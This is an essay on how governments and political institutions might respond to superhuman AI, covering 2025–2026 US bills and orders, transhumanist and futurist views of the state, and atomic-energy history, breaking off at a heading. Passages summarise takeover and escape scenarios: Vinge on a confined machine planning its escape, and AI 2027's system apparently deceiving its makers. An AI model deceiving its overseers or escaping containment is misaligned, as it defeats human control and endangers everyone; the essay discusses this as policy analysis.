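# How Governments and Political Institutions Would Respond to Superhuman Machine Intelligence

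## The question and the terms it needs

Superhuman machine intelligence, more commonly called superintelligence, is a machine system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion as well as chess and translation. Nobody has built one. Several of the companies that make today's most capable AI models have named it as a goal, and the political question is whether public authorities would stop them, set terms for them or let them go ahead.

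Political institutions are the bodies and rules through which a society makes binding decisions, including executives, legislatures, courts, agencies, parties, elections and treaties. For decades, much of the thinking about superintelligence came from futurists and from transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have been using the word "superintelligence" in bills, so we can now compare earlier guesses about how politicians would respond with what they have done.

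### Superhuman and human-level

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". This definition requires both breadth and a large margin over humans. A chess engine beats every grandmaster but lacks breadth, because it cannot do other mental work such as drafting a contract. Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI, could do nearly any mental job, but only about as well as a capable person.

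The distinction between human-level machines and superintelligence matters to a government because of the time that may separate them. Bostrom and his co-authors report that most machine-learning researchers at the time thought human-level machines were more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, depending on the survey, and that superintelligence would probably (75%) follow within thirty years. The forecasts are old, but the gap matters more for politics than the dates do. In thirty years, a legislature could see how human-level machines change the labour market, go through elections fought over the issue and pass a law, whereas in six months it might only have time to hold a hearing.

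Legislators have defined superintelligence differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that works autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. This definition requires less ability than the philosophers' does, since matching humans is enough, but more potential for danger. The bill would therefore cover a human-level system that met the other two conditions, but not a more capable system that could not modify itself.

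### "Super Intelligence" as an official phrase

In American official documents, "Super Intelligence" may now mean AI in general. On 22 September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an executive order (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

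The order's third section gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* applies that term to any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, including film recommenders and banks' fraud filters. The White House has used the new phrase for America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services. In a post that RadarOnline quotes in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump promised to work with states that want to become rich "by having them", which makes sense only if "them" means data centres. The "Super Intelligence Force", whose formation CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), also deals with AI in general.

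The renaming order, number 14434, changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It gave the president's science adviser sixty days, ending on 28 November, to propose a new legal definition to the president, which only Congress could enact. That same day Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the post. It is unclear what power a securities regulator would have to require the term outside the filings of companies it oversees. For now, Washington uses the capitalised phrase for AI of any kind, and lower-case "superintelligence" keeps its older sense.

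### What systems could do in November 2026

At the end of November 2026, the leading models come from a few American companies, with Chinese firms such as Alibaba also competing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max to 16 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that these capabilities are also harder to measure than before. According to press figures on the update, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that length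 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI's and Google's workplace data that benchmarks badly overstate the length of real tasks a model can finish, and that the gap is growing. These systems are far broader than a chess engine and beat most people at some work that a computer can check, but they are not superhuman in the sense above, and this evidence suggests they are not reliably human-level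 either.

### Intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage

Two ideas explain why many writers doubt that governments would have time to respond.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build a system that does AI research twice as fast as its predecessor. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, the new system finishes it in six months, its successor finishes another in three, and the infinite series adds up to twenty-four months. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity, along with slow experiments, would interrupt the series well before its end.

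The example also shows that the dispute is about how much harder improvements may become to find. If each doubling of speed takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the steps last 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on, for a total of 48 months. If each takes twice as much work, every step lasts 12 months, and progress is steady rather than explosive. So a report that AI has sped up research does not by itself settle the matter. Earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study which suggested, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. For an explosion, that factor would have to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the work.

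A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A country would have one if its machines could enter every rival's military networks, disable the missiles before launch and keep rivals out of its own networks. Better fighter aircraft would not be enough, because the other side could still do terrible damage. Bostrom and colleagues treat such a lead as a possible remedy as well as a danger, because an actor that held it might be able to "stabilize the world" if states were failing to coordinate against some catastrophe. The holder could also be a company, in which case its own government would be among the rivals.

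### Contesting, shaping and acquiescing

A government contests superintelligence when it tries to stop, slow or take over its development. It shapes that development when it lets developers continue under conditions such as tests, audits, security rules or liability. It acquiesces when it lets developers proceed on their own terms, whether out of enthusiasm, indifference or ignorance.

The clearest attempt to contest is a pair of bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026), the bills would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal review process is running, and violators could face up to twenty years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

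Hawley and Blumenthal mostly want to shape. Their threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of systems above it would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill also plans for a contest, because it instructs the department to draw up options "including potential nationalization", meaning state ownership, if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

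Voluntary schemes are harder to classify as shaping or acquiescence. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies disclose their models to government. On the day of the renaming, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed an accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A fair test of shaping is whether a developer can refuse and carry on. Here it can, so the accord is close to acquiescence. But the accord may still constrain the companies. According to Arnold & Porter, voluntary standards tend to end up in contracts, insurance policies and the courts' idea of reasonable care, and a listed company that breaks a public promise may face an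 enforcement action.

### Several actors behind one word

In the United States in late 2026, at least five kinds of public body have a role in how the government would respond to superhuman machine intelligence, and sentences that begin "the state would" obscure the disagreements among them.

The US executive branch wants the AI industry to grow. In December 2025 Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The White House later presented it as protecting AI companies from differing state laws, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). New York still plans to enforce its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, from January 2027, and its attorney general has created a unit to do so, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest.

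Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will soon take control. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence. She does not necessarily speak for her party. Even if the party adopted her demands, it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to make them law.

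Courts act after other institutions and can disrupt the plans of all of them. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a New York statute, so a judge may have to decide which prevails if the two conflict. A judge could also enforce a promise that the White House had been willing to leave voluntary.

Security agencies have their own interests. Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency and the Defense Department help design the disclosure framework, alongside the Treasury and the civilian standards institute. An intelligence agency that sees a model find unknown flaws in software may want to use the model in its own operations and keep everyone else from having it. That could bring it into conflict with both a White House eager for commercial release and a legislature that wants the model shut down.

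### The chain of conditions

A government can do more than acquiesce only if four conditions hold. It must notice that superintelligence is coming. It must want to act, even though the same machines could bring wealth and military power. It must also have the means to act. A country with no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models of its time) may object strongly but have nothing to license or seize. In a country that has such developers, the means can include soft nationalization, in which state control grows without a change of owner. Finally, the government must act before an intelligence explosion or someone's decisive advantage leaves it unable to change the outcome.

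If any of the four conditions fails, the result is acquiescence by default, so success is less likely than any single condition suggests. If each condition held with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41% of the time. The 80% is invented, and the conditions are certainly not independent. A warning event, an incident that publicly shows a danger before it has done its greatest harm, could make officials notice the danger and want to act in the same week. Secrecy at the laboratories would delay both notice and action.

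Voters and rival states can affect every link. A rival's progress may persuade a government both that superintelligence is real and that it must not slow down. Voters can also skip the early links. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterms, including about 33 restrictive measures that passed. Concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure drove most of those votes. Enough such measures could slow the building of advanced AI, even though hardly any voters would have had superintelligence in mind.

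## What transhumanists and futurists assume about the state

The first writers to take superintelligence seriously were mostly scientists, engineers, novelists and philosophers, and they often settled the political questions in a few sentences while writing about other subjects. In some of their accounts the state is absent. In others it obstructs progress, builds the machines to beat its rivals, serves some group's plan, or keeps the process safe and fair. The state's role usually depends on another assumption, such as how fast machines will improve or how many people would have to cooperate to stop them.

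### A world government of scientists

The oldest transhumanist ideas of world order predate the digital computer. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024) traces them to two British scientists writing after the First World War, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *Daedalus* (1924), Haldane reasoned that politics had always had to fit institutions to human nature, but that selective breeding might soon change character as quickly as institutions. He thought modern weapons had made nationalism too dangerous, so he wanted a technocratic world government and at first welcomed the League of Nations as a step towards one. Bernal, a Marxist, looked to the Soviet Union and expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead humanity while the old states and empires became relics.

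Bernal treats the state as a tool that scientists would enlarge and use to remake people, who would then need much less of it. The plan works only if the scientists in charge keep serving everyone else, and Bernal himself gave a reason to doubt that they would. He thought that enhanced humans might dominate or wipe out the unenhanced unless the enhanced moved into space, and that those left behind might end up in a "human zoo" managed so cleverly that they wouldn't notice.

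Later writers still wanted world unity but no longer proposed a world state. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" and first headed UNESCO, hoped to achieve unity through education and cultural exchange, though he doubted that shared ideas could fully offset the conflicts that sovereign states make possible. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist of the 1970s, thought computer networks would make government superfluous by letting everyone take part in every decision at once. Yet he also called the idea of leaving reproduction to individuals "primitive" and wanted a UN-sponsored centre to select the cells from which children would grow. Enforcing that centre's choices would require the kind of government he thought unnecessary.

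### The Extropians and the state as an obstacle

Max More, a British philosopher, co-founded the Extropian movement in California in 1988. The movement combined transhumanism with libertarian politics, and many people who later shaped the debate about AI, including Nick Bostrom, took part in its mailing list. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made "Spontaneous Order" one of the movement's five principles. A spontaneous order is a pattern, such as a market, that arises from many separate decisions without anyone designing it. More argued that no group of experts can understand a whole economy, whereas prices combine information that no single person or organisation holds. He concluded that society was evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism "and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents.

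Transhumanist writing mostly portrays the state as an authority that stops people from experimenting on themselves. Max More said that Extropians would "vigorously resist" those who used state coercion to impose their own judgments of what is safe. This reasoning assumes that the person who takes a risk also bears most of the loss. That is roughly true of somebody who swallows an untested drug, but not of a company that builds a machine it cannot control. The people who would suffer most never agreed to the experiment, and the price of the machine does not include the harm to them.

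More softened his position two years later. In a message about the draft of the next version, he explained that he had stopped describing markets as fundamental, since even an economy without money would be compatible with his aims if somebody could make it work and it preserved freedom and experiment. When he announced the near-final text in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". The published version, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), treats law and government as means to happiness and progress, favours the rule of law, and opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power". More had governments in mind, but a reader could apply the same principle to a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

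Many of his fellow Extropians went further than he did in either version. According to Bell and Taillandier, some wanted a minimal state, but most wanted private firms to take over money, policing and even national defence. Tom W. Bell, More's co-founder, proposed a settlement called Extropia in international waters, where no state had jurisdiction.

### Vinge's argument that governments cannot stop it

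Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known statement of the claim that politics makes no difference to whether superintelligence arrives. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point after which progress, now driven by minds better than ours, becomes too fast and strange for people to predict.

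Vinge conceded that it might be impossible. But if it could happen, he wrote, it would, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Laid out in steps, and with the two that he left unstated, the argument runs like this:

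| | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build machines with greater than human intelligence. | Empirical, with a philosophical dispute about whether machines can think |
| 2 | Each advance on the way gives its owner an economic, military or artistic advantage. | Empirical |
| 3 | The advantage is large enough for some capable group to pursue it in spite of fear and law. | Empirical, about motives |
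| 4 | No law or custom will bind every capable group. | Empirical, about politics |
| 5 | A group outside the ban can finish the work alone (unstated). | Empirical, about cost and access |
| 6 | There is no deadline, so a delay does not count as prevention (unstated). | A choice about what "inevitable" means |
| | If superintelligence is possible, somebody will build it. | Conclusion |

Vinge offered a test of the first premise. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which would leave the machines of the day up to ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge wrote that if the minority were right, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because designers would fail to automate their increasingly complex work. Computers kept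 improving well after that, which removes one reason for doubting the premise but does not prove it.

The second premise holds for most of the steps toward superintelligence but may fail at the last one. Vinge thought that a superintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool and that human extinction was one possible result. A builder who believed this would see no advantage in taking the last step. The argument therefore works only if builders do not believe in the danger or do not know which step is the last, and Vinge did expect the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved. The outcome then depends on what builders know, which governments can affect by paying for tests and publishing the results.

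Vinge gave the least support for his third and fourth premises. His reasoning shows why a ban in one country fails if other countries carry on, but he claimed that bans would fail even if all governments were terrified at once. In that case, it is unclear who the "someone else" would be. It could plausibly be a government that signs a ban and cheats, or a private group that escapes notice. How likely these are depends on how well states can watch one another and their own companies, and Vinge did not discuss inspection. The fifth premise depends on how much money and equipment the last stage needs. Hidden work is hard to prevent if it needs only a clever team and ordinary computers, but easier to find if it needs an enormous data centre.

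The sixth assumption overstates the importance of inevitability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that under a weak ban there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence. Over fifty years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a stricter ban cuts the yearly chance to 0.2%, the fifty-year chance falls to about 10%. With either ban, the probability approaches certainty over unlimited time, so Vinge's conclusion would hold, but a government would still have good reason to prefer the stricter one. If the yearly chance shrinks towards zero as states get better at enforcement, the probability may never approach certainty.

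Vinge also thought that governments could not make the machines safe by locking them up or giving them rules. If a confined machine thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could spend five years planning its escape in less than three minutes of their time. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less able, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The point about rules is again empirical, and it could be wrong if customers or armies wanted machines they could rely on.

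He did leave some room for choice. He wrote that people start the process and can set its initial conditions, much as a small push can decide where an avalanche begins. He preferred tools that amplify human intelligence, such as software for teams. His only mention of politics in that part of his plan was that such software, used in a political setting, would strengthen whoever wrote its rules.

### Relinquishment, and how many people it needs

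In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and small groups might be able to use them without the factories and rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He thought people could give up such technologies, and pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaty that followed. Scientists would swear to a code of conduct, and states would run inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Joy recognised that this would conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy. His proposal assumes that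 states can enforce relinquishment, which depends on inspectors being able to detect work that needs little space or equipment.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, answered him in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government, deprive people of cures and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and he wanted more public money for defences. His model was the defence against computer viruses, which had kept up with attackers without anyone banning software. One weakness of the analogy is that people can learn from the many infections a computer network survives, but might not get a second chance if a first superintelligence escaped control.

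In his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist who had worked on this risk since the early 2000s, sorted proposals by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large body, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a task. He noted that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

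He thought that halting a technology usually requires everyone to cooperate, which is impossible, while slowing one down requires only a majority and speeding up a good one requires only a small group. Legislation could help if a single badly designed AI could do only limited damage. It might then be enough for the law to make researchers report their safety methods and to punish those whose machines cause harm, so that most AIs turned out well. But if the first AI to pass some threshold decides everything that follows, he thought somebody must build that one correctly, and the state has almost no part in this. He considered this second case more likely.

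Yudkowsky described the damage that one defector can do as a fact of nature that people cannot change, like the speed of light. He is right about what a superintelligence could do once it exists, but less clearly right about who can build one, which depends partly on who can get computing power and money. His view of governments later changed. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with countries prepared to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. This was close to the strategy he had once called impossible, and he supported it because nobody had learned to build the first superintelligence safely.

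### Hughes, Bostrom and Altman on the state as guarantor

James Hughes, an American sociologist, tried to bring transhumanism back to the left. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argues for a democratic transhumanism, in which public agencies test enhancement technologies for safety and public programmes provide them to people who could not afford them. Hughes assumes that elected governments can regulate these technologies without banning them and that voters will support paying for the programmes.

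Bostrom gave the state a larger role in dealing with AI. Bell and Taillandier recount that he broke with the Extropians over markets, because work that prevents extinction may not be profitable today even though everyone needs it. In a 2002 paper he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how uniform regulation under international law and efficient surveillance could keep several powerful actors cooperating. It also describes a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, which might be a world government or an AI that enforces treaties.

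In the same book, Bostrom expected that a government would try to nationalise a project on its territory if it thought the project was close to success, and he warned that powerful states might also steal or seize projects abroad. The state acting as guarantor can therefore join the race once it understands what is at stake. In his account, a singleton would serve the interests of all parties with a say in its construction. Who benefits would then depend on who has a say, and a state that seized the project would have little reason to share it.

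Sam Altman's two blog posts of early 2015, written when he was president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, are of special interest because he went on to run a frontier AI developer. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine need not be malicious to kill everyone, because almost any goal can make use of resources that people are using. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the second post in the first week of March.

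Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), wanted the US government "and all other governments" to regulate its development. Washington had lost the trust of the technology industry, so a new agency would have to do it. He set out five measures:

1. Officials would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a powerful system or getting help from one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they worked.
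2. Beyond some checkpoint, the law would require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, outside review of code and human approval of each round of self-improvement.
3. The first superhuman system would have to operate under rules that forbade it to harm humanity. It would detect other such systems in development and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding, especially for safety.
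5. Governments would work out a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

He admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third measure, and he doubted that the second would stop anything except accidents. He answered the worry that regulation would let another country take the lead by saying that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to cancel American companies' huge head start and density of talent. The size of that head start has to be measured again each year. He also assumed that the builders would be large groups with investors who did not want to break major laws, nearly the opposite of Vinge's fifth premise.

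One of his assumptions is hard to reconcile with his first post, which said that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", so that things got out of control very quickly. Periodic demonstrations to a regulator are of little use if the important change happens between two of them. His proposal was milder than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it would have let companies keep their methods private, but stricter than the voluntary White House accord he signed in September 2026 as head of OpenAI.

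Altman ended by arguing that people should be able to agree on a strategy quickly, because the differences they usually fight over are tiny next to the difference between humans and something as alien as a superhuman machine. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on building artificial brains, had predicted the opposite in *The Artilect War* (2005). He thought humanity would split over whether to build "artilects," his word for artificial intellects far beyond the human kind. Cosmists would see building them as a kind of religious calling, and Terrans as a mortal danger. He argued that the Terrans would have to strike before the machines grew too strong, and that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions.

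In de Garis's story, the two camps use states as instruments. He assumes that people who disagree about the survival of the species will not compromise, and that enough of them will believe in superintelligence early enough to go to war over it. Altman's agency depends on the same early public belief, and neither he nor de Garis explains where it would come from.

### Two scenarios with dates

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to become gravely concerned around 2026 or 2027, as they saw what AI systems could do. He expected some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He compared the change to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when governments that had ignored a growing danger took measures that would have seemed unthinkable a month before.

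Aschenbrenner's reasons for expecting the state to take charge are mostly military. He argued that superintelligence would decide wars, so no state would leave it to a start-up. He also thought that private laboratories could not keep their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a dangerous period of rapid improvement would need a proper chain of command. He expected a soft form of nationalization rather than an outright takeover. The laboratories might work for the government through contracts and joint ventures, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and would agree to this more or less willingly. In this account, the state is competing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner welcomed its involvement because he trusted officials under a constitution more than the head of a company.

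Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story month by month, with a fictional American company called OpenBrain in the lead. Government steps in by degrees, and for different reasons each time:

| Date in the scenario | What government does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to pool its companies' AI research under state direction. | It has fallen behind and has fewer advanced chips. |
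| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly starts to contract with OpenBrain. | It wants help with cyber operations, data analysis and research. |
| February 2027 | The White House tightens its hold on OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. | Chinese spies have stolen the company's leading model. |
| October 2027 | Government representatives join company leaders on an oversight committee. | A leaked memo shows that the newest system may be deceiving its makers, and the public is furious. |

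The story then has two endings. In one, the committee fears China's progress and lets the company continue, and the machines eventually kill humanity. In the other, it slows down, gives OpenBrain the computing power of rival American companies, and brings in outside researchers, who make the next systems safe. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. The state is a racer until the leak, and it does a guarantor's job only in the second ending. A warning event persuades it to set up the committee, and that event becomes public only because somebody inside the company breaks the rules.

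Both scenarios assume that officials will see AI as a source of military power before they see much else in it. By the end of November 2026, Washington's voluntary measures fell far short of the project Aschenbrenner predicted, though his timeline still had a year or more left. Scenarios are a poor guide to probability. Each dated step in *AI 2027* may be plausible even if the whole sequence is unlikely, as its writers know. The scenario is more useful for showing things like how much depends on a single leak.

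### The roles and what they rest on

| Role of the state | Who gives it that role | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Esfandiary; Yudkowsky in 2008, if the first machine decides everything | The machines, or the few people who build the first one, settle the outcome. |
| Obstacle | More in 1996; Kurzweil, on broad bans | Mistakes stay small enough for people to learn from them. |
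| Racer | Vinge; Aschenbrenner; *AI 2027* for most of its length | The gain from being first outweighs the fear of the machine. |
| Instrument | Haldane and Bernal; de Garis | A group with a plan can take hold of the state and keep it to that plan. |
| Guarantor | Joy; Hughes; Bostrom; Altman | Governments can learn enough in time and make nearly everyone comply. |

Some of these assumptions contradict each other, and evidence can help decide between them. If mistakes with advanced AI stay small, More and Kurzweil are right to fear regulation more than the technology. If the advantage of being first always outweighs other concerns, Joy's inspectors will never gain access. Voters also rarely appear in these accounts. Hughes relies on them, and public anger matters in *AI 2027*, but most of the accounts treat a government as a single decision-maker.

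### Criticism of transhumanism as a politics

Scholars have objected to more than this tradition's forecasts. Bell and Taillandier, political theorists at Cambridge, find three habits in both its socialist and its liberal branches. Transhumanists try to improve human nature rather than institutions. They leave it to scientific or economic elites to decide where humanity should go, which the two scholars call vanguardism. And they put humanity as a whole, including its enhanced descendants, ahead of nations and states. Bell and Taillandier write that the ultimate aim, in most cases, is a world without politics as we know it.

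This helps explain why so many of the accounts above say little about how a government would reach a decision. Someone who expects better minds to end political conflict has little reason to study how institutions work. The article is a history of six men, chosen for their influence and variety, and does not claim to be exhaustive. It does not cover Joy or the Altman of 2015, who both proposed agencies, inspections and laws. So the charge of ignoring institutions fits More and Esfandiary much better than it fits writers on superintelligence as a whole.

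*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, treats continuity as desirable during the arrival of superintelligence, to the extent that one dislikes sudden shifts in wealth and power. Bell and Taillandier's more specific complaint about Bostrom is that this has conservative implications, because it would preserve today's unequal order until the transition is over and only then share out the benefits. The risk is that those who hold power through the transition would decide whether to share. But the paper's claim is conditional, and a sudden shift in power could easily leave the poor worse off than continuity would.

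Alexander Thomas, in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), objects that transhumanists discuss enhancement as if people would choose it freely, unaffected by the economy that produces it. He argues that under today's advanced capitalism, companies would develop these technologies for profit, and competition would press people to treat themselves as equipment to be upgraded. If he is right, removing the state as an obstacle would not give individuals the freedom to direct themselves that More hoped for, because they would face employers and technology companies with no regulator in between.

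The harshest critique comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build general AI, among both those who promise utopia and those who warn of extinction. Independently of that history, they argue that companies should not build systems meant to do everything, because engineers can properly test only systems built for a defined task.

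Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the critique, like a conspiracy theory, lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything, and that it leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. The history in Bell and Taillandier partly supports both sides. Haldane and Bernal were socialists, as the reply would suggest, but they and Huxley also advocated forms of eugenics.

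Transhumanists have also accused one another of vanguardism. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticized Bostrom's plans on these grounds in 2015. Nearly twenty years earlier, More had written that Extropians had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts". He wanted to leave the decision to the market, which at present means leaving it to a handful of companies whose executives are also unelected experts.

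## How states treated earlier powerful technologies

History only partly supports Vinge's claim that no law can stop a sufficiently rewarding technology. Governments have kept some useful technologies out of private hands for years and lost control of others almost at once. They were best at controlling technologies that needed large industrial plants or rare materials, and worst at controlling ideas that anyone could copy.

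A state can also control a technology without holding it back. In 1945 the American government controlled atomic energy completely and used that control to build bombs as fast as it could. So it matters what officials were trying to achieve as well as whether they succeeded.

### Atomic energy

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, urged his colleagues to keep their results secret and helped warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of these works, by Katja Grace, finds that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

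The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract. Because the government paid for nearly everything, it never had to take the technology from a private owner.

Congress then wrote the monopoly into law. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it until the commission released it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this "born secret" rule as a precedent for restricting AI research.

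The law came less than eight years after the discovery of fission and one year after Hiroshima. The government's domestic monopoly lasted until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors, and the secrecy rule is still in force. The United States lost its international monopoly sooner, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Toby Ord, another of the researchers Hatz reviews, infers that even wartime security like the Manhattan Project's would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader.

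The United States also tried to put nuclear technology under international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. He said a country would give up a winning weapon only if it had "a guarantee of safety" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and blocked the plan. According to the research Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring in the United States also weakened it. The same research describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when serious people discussed giving up a monopoly on a weapon.

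### Recombinant DNA

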